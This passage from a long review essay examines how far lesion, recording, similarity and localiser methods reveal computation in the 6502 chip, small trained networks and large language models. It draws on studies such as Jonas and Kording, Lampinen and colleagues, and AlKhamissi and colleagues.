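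The larger groups are no easier to interpret. Some of the 1,565 transistors with no effect may serve instructions that the games don't use before their first frame. The 1,560 that stopped every game must include those the chip needs to run any program. Forcing a transistor on is also not quite the same as removing it, because a transistor stuck on can hold a shared wire at the wrong voltage and disturb working parts.

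The effect of a disturbance depends on when it happens. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) disturbed single transistors in the same simulation. Disturbing one of them affected many others at one moment, but few or almost none at two earlier moments.

Jonas and Kording suggest that damaging a larger part, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they regard localisation at any scale as only the first step towards understanding. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Science News (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, 2016) that the lesion experiment captured the core problem of his field, which is that researchers can assign functions to areas without understanding how the brain computes.

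### Recordings from every transistor

In the other analyses, Jonas and Kording left the chip undisturbed. They first treated each transistor's switch from off to on as the equivalent of a nerve cell firing, and plotted its firing rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single smooth peak. But none of the five they present is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the chip's activity change as a game moves from one stage to the next.

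They then averaged the switching over patches of the chip, much as fMRI averages activity over tissue. The averages looked like brain signals, and each patch had its own rhythms. Neuroscientists sometimes take such rhythms as a clue to how brain regions communicate, but in the chip they are a by-product of the computation and reveal little about where information flows.

Granger causality is a more direct attempt to trace influence between regions. It compares two predictions of the activity Y in one patch. The first uses only the past of Y, and the second also uses the past of another patch, X. With the 20 time steps that Jonas and Kording chose, the basic comparison is:

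Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a₂₀Y(t−20) + error

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a₂₀Y(t−20) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b₂₀X(t−20) + error

X is said to "Granger-cause" Y if the past values of X and Y together predict Y reliably better than the past values of Y alone. Only some of the results matched the chip's design.

| Influence | Result of the analysis | Actual design |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder on status bits | Present | Present |
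| Registers on accumulator (the register that collects results) | Present | Present |
| One part of the decoder on the other | Present in Donkey Kong | Absent |
| Accumulator on registers | Absent in Pitfall | Present |

These errors occurred even though Jonas and Kording had placed the patches over known functional parts, which a neuroscientist could not do as confidently. A researcher also cannot tell from a correct arrow, such as one showing that the registers influence the accumulator, whether the chip is adding, subtracting or copying.

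The last analysis used all the transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a large table of activity, X, as the product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ WH

Here W gives each transistor's share in a few patterns, H gives each pattern's strength over time, and no entry is negative. Jonas and Kording used six patterns, the number they found easiest to interpret, and compared them with 25 known signals. One pattern closely followed the clock signal that synchronizes the chip's operations, and another followed it in the opposite phase. A third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

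This was the most successful of the recordings, because it picked up the clock and the read-write signal, which are real and important. But Jonas and Kording could name the patterns only because they had the list of signals to compare them with. The clock also ticks the same way whatever the chip is calculating, so finding it does not help locate the adder.

An algorithm used the chip's complete wiring diagram to sort the transistors around three registers by their connections. It found one group that stores bits, others that mostly invert signals, and another that controls the registers' access to a shared set of wires. These groups correspond more closely to functions than anything in the recordings, but they don't show how the chip executes an instruction.

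### Were the games a fair test?

Starting a game involves many of the chip's functions, so it is a poor task for isolating any one of them. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step. But they reply that neuroscientists face the same difficulty, because even a simple laboratory task requires attention, perception and other processes at the same time.

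That reply is only partly convincing. The studies of reading, faces and language all compared a task or stimulus with a control, and the better ones chose stimuli that could distinguish between rival explanations. Jonas and Kording didn't try this standard brain-imaging design, which would have meant comparing a program that adds with an otherwise identical program that doesn't. Their results are strong evidence against the hope that enough data from unselected behaviour will reveal a computation, but weaker evidence against carefully designed experiments.

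A contrast between those two programs would probably have highlighted the arithmetic unit, but it would not have shown how the unit adds. To find that out, an experimenter could isolate one small piece of circuit, feed it all eight combinations of three input bits, and check that its two outputs fit the rules for the sum and the carry. Jonas and Kording accept that researchers might find an adder this way if they understood binary code and could control the piece's inputs and outputs. Without knowing the code, they would have a complete list of on and off states but might not recognise it as addition.

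Even then they would know which inputs produce which outputs but not the steps in between, because engineers can build a circuit that adds in several ways. For this reason, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to Lazebnik and to Jonas and Kording, argues that a description of a circuit should preserve how it computes a function as well as its inputs and outputs.

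The chip may also be a limited guide to the brain. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that large mammalian brains have far more functional specialisation than the chip, which could make localisation and tuning more informative in brains. But they also point out that cells within a single brain area often respond very differently from one another. In most other respects the chip should be easier to analyse, because it has one type of transistor and behaves identically every time, and the experimenter can observe and change everything. Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, likewise notes that a radio, unlike a cell, comes with a manual and did not arise from a chaotic process of evolution.

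The chip differs from a brain in a way that weakens the comparison. It can run any program, and the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are in memory, not in the processor's transistors. The processor has no part devoted to one game, so lesions could not have revealed one. Learning and evolution change the connections in a brain, so it can have parts specialised for faces or language. The chip is therefore not evidence against specialised brain regions, but it does show that researchers cannot infer specialisation just because a lesion stops one task and spares others.

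Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, argues that living things also have a separate software layer, the genome, and that biologists can edit it to change an organism without deeply understanding the system. He is replying to Lazebnik, who took the ability to fix something as the mark of understanding it. If Kamoun is right, a successful repair is weak evidence that anyone knows how the system works.

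### Removing several parts at once

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned a small network that an evolutionary algorithm, rather than a person, had designed to play Space Invaders. The intact network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves.

Removing neuron 0 made little difference to the score, but removing only its connection to itself lowered the score more than removing any other single connection. The neuron represents the move "do nothing". An input raises its activity, and its connection to itself keeps that activity down. Without that connection, the player does nothing too often and gets shot. Removing the input as well prevents this, as does removing the whole neuron.

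Some invented scores show the pattern.

| Input | Self-connection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 300 |
| Removed | Present | 300 |
| Present | Removed | 100 |
| Removed | Removed | 300 |

Fakhar and Hilgetag measured each part's importance by its Shapley value, an idea from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average change in score it makes when the parts are added back in every possible order. In the invented example, adding the input first lowers the score by 200, and adding it second changes nothing, so its value is −100. Adding the self-connection first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the score by 200, so its value is +100. Removing parts one at a time from the intact network would have made the input look irrelevant.

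The real network had too many combinations to try, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most important. They stress that a Shapley value does not reveal what a part computes. They worked out the mechanism afterwards by following the activity of the neurons involved, and knowing which move each output neuron stood for helped. Activity alone can mislead even about importance. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit whose activity barely fluctuated but whose contribution to the output was large.

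### Recovering the chip's structure

Wang and Kording returned to the 6502 to find out which transistors affect which others. They disturbed every transistor that behaved differently from the rest and recorded what changed within half a clock cycle. Then they trained a transformer on half of the transistors to predict these effects from undisturbed activity, and tested it on the other half.

The task is hard because causal links are rare. In one stretch of Donkey Kong there were only about 300 among 36,000 pairs of transistors. Wang and Kording scored each method by its average precision, which is 1 if the method ranks every true link above every false one. The transformer averaged 0.48 and Granger causality 0.13. The transformer did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders, although it was trained only on Donkey Kong. But to train it, Wang and Kording needed thousands of known effects,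 which researchers studying a brain would first have to obtain by intervening. The result is also a list of links between transistors, and someone would still have to group the transistors into registers and adders.

Hardware engineers do take that further step. Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering*, divide the work into extracting the wiring and discovering what the circuit is for, and regard the extraction as fairly well understood. According to *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware*, functional modules are relatively easy to find by matching patterns in the wiring, but the logic that controls them is harder to separate out. The paper's method identified the control registers in circuits as complex as the 8051 microprocessor. Balazs Beregnyei derived a circuit diagram of the 6502 from a photograph of the chip,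 according to NESdev Wiki (*Visual6502wiki/Balazs' schematic and documents*).

These engineers had a great advantage because they knew what kinds of parts to look for. Lazebnik, quoted by Bayblab (*Can a biologist fix a radio?*, 2006), likewise observed that an engineer can recognise a trigger or an amplifier in the diagram of an unfamiliar device. Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that their study lacked a prior theory of which structures do what, and that more data would not have made up for the missing theory.

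Neuroscientists have no comparable catalogue of the brain's parts, so they have to propose candidates and test them. Jonas and Kording think this could succeed if the brain is simple enough for someone to guess the right model, but they warn that otherwise the search may never converge.

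## Small networks trained on known functions

Engineers know how the 6502 chip works, but unlike brains and language models, the chip didn't learn what it does. Researchers can instead train a small neural network on a function they choose, so that they study a system that learned and still know what it was trained to compute. They can then check whether the network's most active parts matter most for computing that function.

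### Large activations and small weights

A network can add two numbers, x₁ and x₂, using two hidden units between the inputs and the output. Each unit copies one number, and the output adds the copies. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, and do the reverse for the second unit, the hidden activations for the inputs 3 and 4 change from 3 and 4 to 30 and 0.4. The output is still 0.1 × 30 + 10 × 0.4 = 7.

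Comparing activity during adding with activity at rest would now pick out the first unit, because its activation is typically 100 times as large as the second unit's. Yet both units contribute to the sum as before. Ablation correctly identifies both, because setting either unit to zero still removes one of the two numbers from the total.

A more general change alters the results of ablation too. In a linear network, every unit simply adds up its weighted inputs. If the matrix W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ holds the weights out of it, the network turns an input x into W₂W₁x. Take any matrix G whose effect another matrix, G⁻¹, can undo. Then:

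W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)

The networks on the two sides have different hidden activations but compute the same function. Rescaling is the case where G multiplies each unit by its own factor. Other choices of G mix the units, for example by replacing the two copies with their sum and difference.

| Network | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x₁ | x₂ | first + second |
| Rescaled | 10x₁ | 0.1x₂ | 0.1 × first + 10 × second |
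| Mixed | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | first |

In the mixed network, ablating the second unit changes nothing, and ablating the first makes the output always 0. The addition now happens in the hidden layer instead of at the output. If the steps count as part of a computation, the mixed network performs a different computation from the original, even though both give the same output for every input. The rescaled network takes the same steps as the original, with numbers of different sizes.

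Most real networks are not linear. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Rescaling by a positive factor still works in these networks, but mixing generally doesn't.

### When the hidden states reflect the task

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed all the two-layer linear networks that reach the lowest possible training error on a task. They found that the hidden states could take almost any form. For a task that linked items to places in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden states in the shape of an elephant, without making the outputs worse. They also trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until its activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still gave each training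 image the same label as before.

Braun and colleagues then looked for conditions that would tie the hidden states to the task. Good performance on new data is not enough, and neither is robustness to noise in the inputs, because both depend only on the overall function W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the weights does tie them together. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error rises with this quantity:

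‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared hidden activations over all training inputs X, and the second is the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Large activations magnify errors in the outgoing weights, and large outgoing weights magnify errors in the incoming ones, so both must be small for the network to be robust.

For the adding networks, if x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and the squares of each sum to 1 over the training inputs, the quantity is 4 for the original network, 5 for the mixed one and about 200 for the rescaled one. The lowest possible value is 2.83, for a network whose hidden layer carries only the sum x₁ + x₂.

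In the networks most robust to weight noise, the training data determine how similar the hidden states for any two inputs are, which rules out the elephant. The data still don't determine what each unit does, because rotating all the hidden states together doesn't change their similarities, so the sum could be in either unit or spread over both.

A researcher can sometimes undo such mixing. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. These networks feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. The researchers compared two tasks that require different processing: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks that used tanh, a smooth response function, most units took part in both tasks, and ablating the units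 more involved in one task did not selectively impair that task.

Saha and colleagues then searched for a matrix, like G, that would gather the information for each task into its own set of directions. Removing each set mainly impaired a different task, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation. On a measure that also accounts for damage to the other task, the score was 0.00 for removing units. For removing directions, it was 0.37 if the matrix could only rotate the hidden states and 0.47 if it could also stretch them.

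This is good evidence that a system can have separable functions without specialised units, and the same might be true of grammar and meaning in the human language network. But Saha and colleagues used the correct answers for both tasks to find the matrix. Their method can separate functions a researcher has already listed, but it doesn't show how the network carries them out.

### An easy feature and a hard one

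Braun and colleagues built their elephants deliberately. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, examined what ordinary training produces. Their simplest network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to report two features:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The remaining 27 inputs affect neither feature. The network learned to output both features perfectly, even for combinations of inputs not used in training. Each feature determines one yes-or-no answer, so both have the same role once the network has computed them.

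In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented a feature. They predicted every unit's activation from the feature's value and calculated how much of the variance the prediction explained. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance, and the hard one explained around 5%. Variance scales with the square of distance, so changing the easy feature moves the hidden state about three times as far as changing the hard one.

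Most units responded to the easy feature, and even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. A researcher who labelled each unit by what it responded to most would conclude that the network mainly copies one of its inputs.

The hard feature's signal was weak but still fully effective. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the hidden states for a feature's two values, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature for every input without changing its answer about the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller change. Its signal resembles the second unit of the rescaled network, whose small activation has a large effect.

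### Principal components and similarity analysis

Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation, so its first components tend to capture the strongest signals. In this network, the first two components separated the inputs into two clusters by the easy feature and showed almost nothing of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. When the network was trained on additional easy features, the hard feature appeared in still later components.

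Sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness. Interpretability researchers use these small networks to represent a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their training penalises the squared error in reconstructing the activations, and missing a strong feature adds more to that error than missing a weak one.

Another common method, representational similarity analysis, compares systems whose units don't correspond, such as a network and a brain. A researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems, measures how far apart each system's response patterns are for each pair of stimuli, and checks whether the two sets of distances agree (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*).

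The following invented distances show how a strong feature can dominate the comparison. The four inputs, one for each combination of the easy and hard features, form six pairs. Two pairs differ only in the easy feature, two only in the hard feature, and two in both.

| What differs between the two inputs | Network trained on both features | Trained on easy only | Trained on hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
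| Hard feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy feature | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both features | 3.16 | 3 | 1 |

The distances in the network trained on both features correlate at 0.998 with those in the easy-only network and at −0.44 with those in the hard-only network. If both features moved the hidden state equally far, each correlation would be 0.5. The network outputs the hard feature without error, yet it appears dissimilar to the hard-only network in this analysis.

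Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained to compute both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained on only the easy one and very different from networks trained on only the hard one. Some networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easier features of the same inputs than like each other.

This complicates comparisons between brains and models. Researchers often measure how well one person's brain responses predict another's, and treat the result as a ceiling on how well any model could predict them. But two people might compute the same feature using incompatible codes, in which case one person's responses wouldn't predict the part of the other's that encodes the feature. A model could therefore reach the ceiling and still lack that feature.

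*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, which seems to conflict with these findings. The proof defines representational similarity by how well the input can be reconstructed, and functional similarity by what a further stage could read out. If two hidden layers preserve the same information about the input, a further stage could use either one for the same tasks, but the proof doesn't show which tasks each network actually performs.

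### Why the easy feature dominates

Part of the difference comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the variance that feature explained kept growing long afterward, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the difference shrank, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

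The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of X and Y is 1 by checking that "X or Y" is true and "X and Y" is false. It can also check whether either "X without Y" or "Y without X" is true.

| X, Y | Units for "X or Y" and "X and Y" | Units for "X without Y" and "Y without X" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
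| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Units for "X or Y" and "X and Y" give the same response to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The other pair of units distinguishes those inputs but gives the same response to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each code loses information that the other keeps, so no later stage can fully convert one into the other. A network with a large hidden layer may use several such codes at once, which spreads the computation of the hard feature over many directions.

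To allow for this, the team measured the variance explained by every combination of the inputs relevant to the hard feature. The gap remained large when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature had a slight advantage. The two causes therefore account for most of the effect. But a researcher can use this correction only after identifying the inputs the hard feature depends on, which are often unknown in a brain.

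Other properties of the training also affect how strongly a network represents a feature. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, and transformers usually represented features more strongly if they had to report them earlier. There are also exceptions to the bias, such as the ResNet, a type of image network that represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, although it learned colour first. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that strong signals always belong to simple features.

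### Computing with encrypted states

Someone who knew what to look for could easily read both features from the small network's hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them, to show that a system can compute without any such readable code. Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, compares this encryption to a locked glovebox in which a jeweller's employee can assemble a ring but cannot take out the gold.

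Gentry explains a simple version that uses whole numbers. The key is a secret odd number, p. Someone who holds the key encrypts a bit by choosing a small random number, odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0, and adding a random multiple of p. They decrypt the result by subtracting the nearest multiple of p and checking whether the remainder is odd.

This scheme can compute the hard feature from the small network. Let p be 101, and let W, X, Y and Z be 1, 0, 1 and 1.

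| Input | Bit | Small number | Multiple of 101 | Encrypted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 3 | 707 | 710 |
| X | 0 | 4 | 1,313 | 1,317 |
| Y | 1 | 5 | 1,010 | 1,015 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1,515 | 1,516 |

Someone without the key can add the encrypted values to get 4,558. The owner of the key subtracts 45 × 101 = 4,545 and is left with 13, which is odd, so the answer is 1. Whether an encrypted value is odd or even reveals nothing about the value it stands for. For example, 710 and 1,516 are even, but both stand for 1.

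Multiplying encrypted values works the same way, and addition and multiplication are enough to build any logical circuit. But the small numbers grow with each operation, and decryption fails once they get too large compared with p. Gentry's solution is to periodically run the decryption procedure itself on encrypted data, which produces a fresh encryption with a smaller remainder.

Real keys are far longer than 101. As far as cryptographers know, nobody without the key can feasibly tell whether an encrypted value stands for 0 or 1. Contrasts, decoders and similarity analysis would therefore find nothing in such a system's internal states, even when it computed correctly.

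Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, ran GPT-2 small under encryption, so the server could not read the prompt, any intermediate state or the words it generated. Each new token took 544 seconds on one powerful graphics processor. *Cachemir* (2026), using a different system, reports about 97 seconds per token for the larger Llama-3-8B. Without encryption, such models produce many tokens per second.

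The example is strong evidence that computation doesn't require readable states. But Kanpak and Unat's server held the model's weights unencrypted, along with the sequence of operations, so its owner could still study the algorithm without reading any activations. Activation patching could also work if both runs used the same key and the experimenter could see the decrypted outputs.

### Constraints on learned codes

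Nothing pushes brains or trained networks towards concealing their states, and some constraints may favour readable ones. One is that encrypted computation takes extra resources. Another is that the computation has to tolerate noise. The strength of real synapses fluctuates, and Braun and colleagues showed that noise in the weights favours hidden states that reflect the task. Learning may also reach some solutions much more easily than others. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such shared constraints could explain why the internal states of different networks and brains often resemble one another. They also give a less encouraging explanation, that these systems may mainly share the easiest features.

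A layer can represent two features in a readable form without representing them equally strongly. The small network's output was a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so that layer had to represent both features in a form that a weighted sum could extract. Even so, only about 5% of its variance was devoted to the hard feature. Ignoring variance and giving every direction in the layer equal weight would not solve the problem either. The network had only two outputs, so all but two of those directions had no effect on them, and a researcher would mostly be studying noise.

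Causal tests can show that a signal matters, but Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons why the resulting account may be incomplete. Researchers usually choose which signals to intervene on using regression, principal components or clustering, so they may never test a signal these methods missed. A strong intervention on one signal can also overwhelm others that normally contribute to the same behaviour, making that signal look like the only cause.

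Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking that the proposed mechanisms explain all of it. A researcher who removed the easy feature's signal from the small network would see that the network still answered correctly about the hard feature, and would know to look for another mechanism. For a brain or a large language model, nobody has a complete list of the behaviours to check.

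## Language and theory-of-mind units in large language models

Researchers know what they trained a small network to compute, but they have no such specification for a large language model, so some have borrowed the functional localiser from neuroscience. Finding the human language network requires only sentences, non-words and a way to record activity, all of which are available for a model. Researchers can then switch off the units they find and test the model again.

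### Finding language units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran the language localiser on 18 models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. For each one, they recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer and counted each number in it as a unit. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer therefore has 131,072 units.

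They then compared each unit's response to sentences with its response to non-words, using Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average sizes of the unit's activation for sentences and for non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the corresponding standard deviations. A high t means that the unit responds more to sentences than to non-words, by an amount that is large compared with its usual variation. The team defined the model's language network as the 1% of units with the highest t, or about 1,300 units in the example.

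On new stimuli, these units behaved much like the human language network. They responded most to sentences and less to word lists, jabberwocky and non-words. They also responded more to ordinary language than to equations, computer code and random characters. Randomly chosen units responded differently. The language units also predicted people's brain responses to sentences better than random units did, mainly when the team used only a small share of the units.

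### Removing the language units

In ten of the models, the team set the language units to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of other units chosen at random. The intact models all continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" when its language units were set to zero, but finished the sentence correctly when the random units were.

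Tests of grammar and language understanding showed the same pattern. Removing 0.125% of the units, about 160 in a model with 131,072, lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 when the same number of units was removed at random. Models lost much more of their ability to judge whether a sentence was acceptable or a review was positive than of their ability to draw some kinds of inference from a text.

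People with aphasia can often still do arithmetic and reason about other minds, but AlKhamissi and colleagues report that a model without its language units cannot do any task posed in words. The ablation shows that these units are necessary for such tasks, but not that they are specific to language. Removing any unit that all of the model's processing relied on would have the same effect, just as removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped the 6502 chip from starting any of its games.

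### Abnormal states, outliers and missing units

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, reject the conclusion that these units form a language network, partly because zeroing can put a model in an abnormal state. Suppose a unit's activation is usually about 52 for sentences and 48 for non-words. Replacing it with the average, 50, removes the information about which kind of input the model received and changes the activation by only 2. Setting it to zero removes the same information but changes the activation by about 50, so the abnormal value alone could make the model fail. Zeroing is especially drastic in the residual stream because it erases everything earlier layers have added there.

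Hanna and colleagues also suspect that the localiser selected outlier units, whose activations can be 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Models depend heavily on these units, and even storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activation tends to select them because all their values are large.

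The t-test doesn't select units for the language network merely because their activations are large. Suppose a unit averages 5 for sentences and 4 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 2. Multiplying all its activations by 20 would raise the difference from 1 to 20 and the standard deviation from 2 to 40, leaving t unchanged. But outliers, the units with unusually large activations, may also respond reliably to the difference between sentences and non-words. If even a few of them were selected, zeroing them could account for much of the damage. Comparison with random units doesn't rule this out, because a random 1% of units would contain few outliers. Researchers could check by ablating all the selected units except the known outliers.

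The remaining objection is that a necessary set of units may not be sufficient. Removing a few units can ruin a model's grammar even if the localiser missed most of the units the model uses for it. To test whether a set is sufficient, researchers have to keep it intact and disrupt everything else. Hanna and colleagues did this with circuits, which they define as parts of a model that can reproduce most of its performance on a task on their own.

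### Units for grammatical agreement

Sentences and strings of non-words differ in many ways, so a narrower contrast should give units that are easier to interpret. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones. They tested seven models on 67 grammatical phenomena, with 1,000 sentence pairs per phenomenon.

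When the team ran the localiser separately on two halves of the sentence pairs, the two sets of units overlapped by between 63% and 95%, depending on the phenomenon. To test whether the localiser was just selecting outlier units with unusually large activations, they ran it on grammatical sentences only, with half randomly labelled "ungrammatical". The overlap would have stayed high if the method always selected the same outliers, but it fell to the 1% expected by chance. This is good evidence against the outlier explanation in their study. It doesn't rule out that explanation for the original language localiser, because outliers could respond to the much greater difference between sentences and non-words.

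Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on the matching phenomenon by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Replacing activations with their averages also had a larger effect for the selected units than for random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on zeroing. But the drop ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. Ablation did not lower accuracy most on the phenomena with the most consistent units, so how reliable a localiser is says little about how important the units it finds are.

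No unit was selected for all 67 phenomena, which counts against a general grammar module in these models. Agreement was the main exception to this fragmentation. English has agreement between subjects and verbs ("the dogs bark"), between determiners and nouns ("these dogs"), and between words like "herself" and the person they refer to. Units for one type of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with units for the other types, but by only 6% to 8% with units for other parts of grammar. The same tendency appeared in Russian and Chinese.

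Some of the shared units could be responding to any unexpected word rather than to agreement specifically. In another control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs so that a sentence's meaning changed but it stayed grammatical. The units that distinguished these sentences from the originals overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only a little less than the units for different types of agreement overlapped with each other. The team describes its analyses as mainly correlational because it didn't test whether the shared units in particular are important for several types of agreement.

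### Theory of mind and arithmetic

AlKhamissi and colleagues also adapted two localisers for abilities other than language. One, which neuroscientists use to find the theory-of-mind network, compares stories in which someone has a false belief with stories in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Both kinds of story involve an inaccurate representation of the world, but only the first requires the reader to think about a mind. The other compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, a contrast that engages the multiple-demand network in people.

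If a model had a network for demanding reasoning, removing it should reduce performance most on the hardest mathematical problems. This happened in three of the ten models. In four of the ten, removing the theory-of-mind units reduced performance more than removing random units did on a test about where a character will look for an object.

The theory-of-mind localiser used only ten stories of each kind. That is enough to find the network in a person, but it is a small sample for choosing among a hundred thousand or more units in a model. The procedure also always selects 1% of the units, so even if none responded to beliefs, it would still produce a "theory-of-mind network" made up of the units whose activity happened to differ most between the two sets of stories.

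Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) put these localisers through a harder test in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters and took three tests of theory of mind and three of mathematical or visual reasoning. In each model, the researchers set one of three groups of units to zero: the localiser's top 1%, the 1% with the lowest activation during the task, or a random 1%.

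Removing the top units did not lower scores significantly more than removing the controls on any of the six tests. On one set of mathematical problems, removing the least active units lowered scores significantly more than removing either the top units or the random ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, the units found by the arithmetic localiser were more important than those found by the theory-of-mind localiser.

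These failures are serious because they contradict the reason for using a contrast. They may have occurred because there were few stories and the arithmetic problems involved only addition and subtraction. Another possible explanation is that a weakly active unit can have a large effect on the output, as in the rescaled adding network. And if zeroing harms models mainly by creating abnormal states, the damage may depend more on which values it disturbs than on which task the zeroed units serve.

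### A link between theory of mind and pragmatics

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, obtained a more positive result with larger localisers. They asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. They had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each condition, based on stories neuroscientists had used in brain-scanning studies. The stories covered false beliefs, communicative intentions, economic games and moral responsibility.

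The team selected at most 1% of a model's units and kept only those with a statistically significant contrast between the two kinds of story. As a control, they removed an equal number of units that responded almost equally to both kinds. Across 20 models, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics, on the scale of the team's statistical model. These drops were reliably larger than those from removing the control units, but only by 0.06 and 0.07, so removing the control units did about three quarters as much damage.

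The small effect may explain why Jamaa and colleagues found none. Tsvilodub and colleagues used ten times as many stories per condition and pooled their results over 20 models and eight versions of the localiser, which makes a weak effect easier to detect. When they examined the versions separately, only those based on false beliefs and economic games clearly did more harm than the control. The version based on communicative intentions did not, although it should have been the most relevant to pragmatics.

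It is also unclear whether the units represent beliefs. Removing them had a similar effect on entity tracking, in which a model must remember which object is in which box. Stories about false beliefs often involve an object that someone moves, so a model could need the same units for both tasks just to keep track of the object. Removing the units did not reliably lower performance on general language tests, but the team also could not show that it harmed pragmatics more than language.

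### From activation to effect

Choosing units by their activation can work worse than choosing them at random. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) looked for neurons specific to English, Chinese or Vietnamese in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. An existing method selects neurons likely to be active in one language but not in others. Le and Li's method works backwards from the model's output, dividing credit for it among the neurons that contributed, then selects neurons whose contributions are unusually concentrated in one language. Le and Li set each group of neurons to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice test in the target language.

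| Target language | Neurons chosen by activation | Random neurons | Neurons chosen by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | −3.3 | −11.0 |
| Chinese | −0.6 | −3.1 | −1.6 |
| Vietnamese | +1.1 | −1.2 | −14.9 |

The table gives the change in score in percentage points. Removing neurons chosen by activation hardly changed the score, and removing random neurons did more harm in all three languages. A neuron can evidently be active whenever the text is in Vietnamese without the model needing it to answer questions in Vietnamese.

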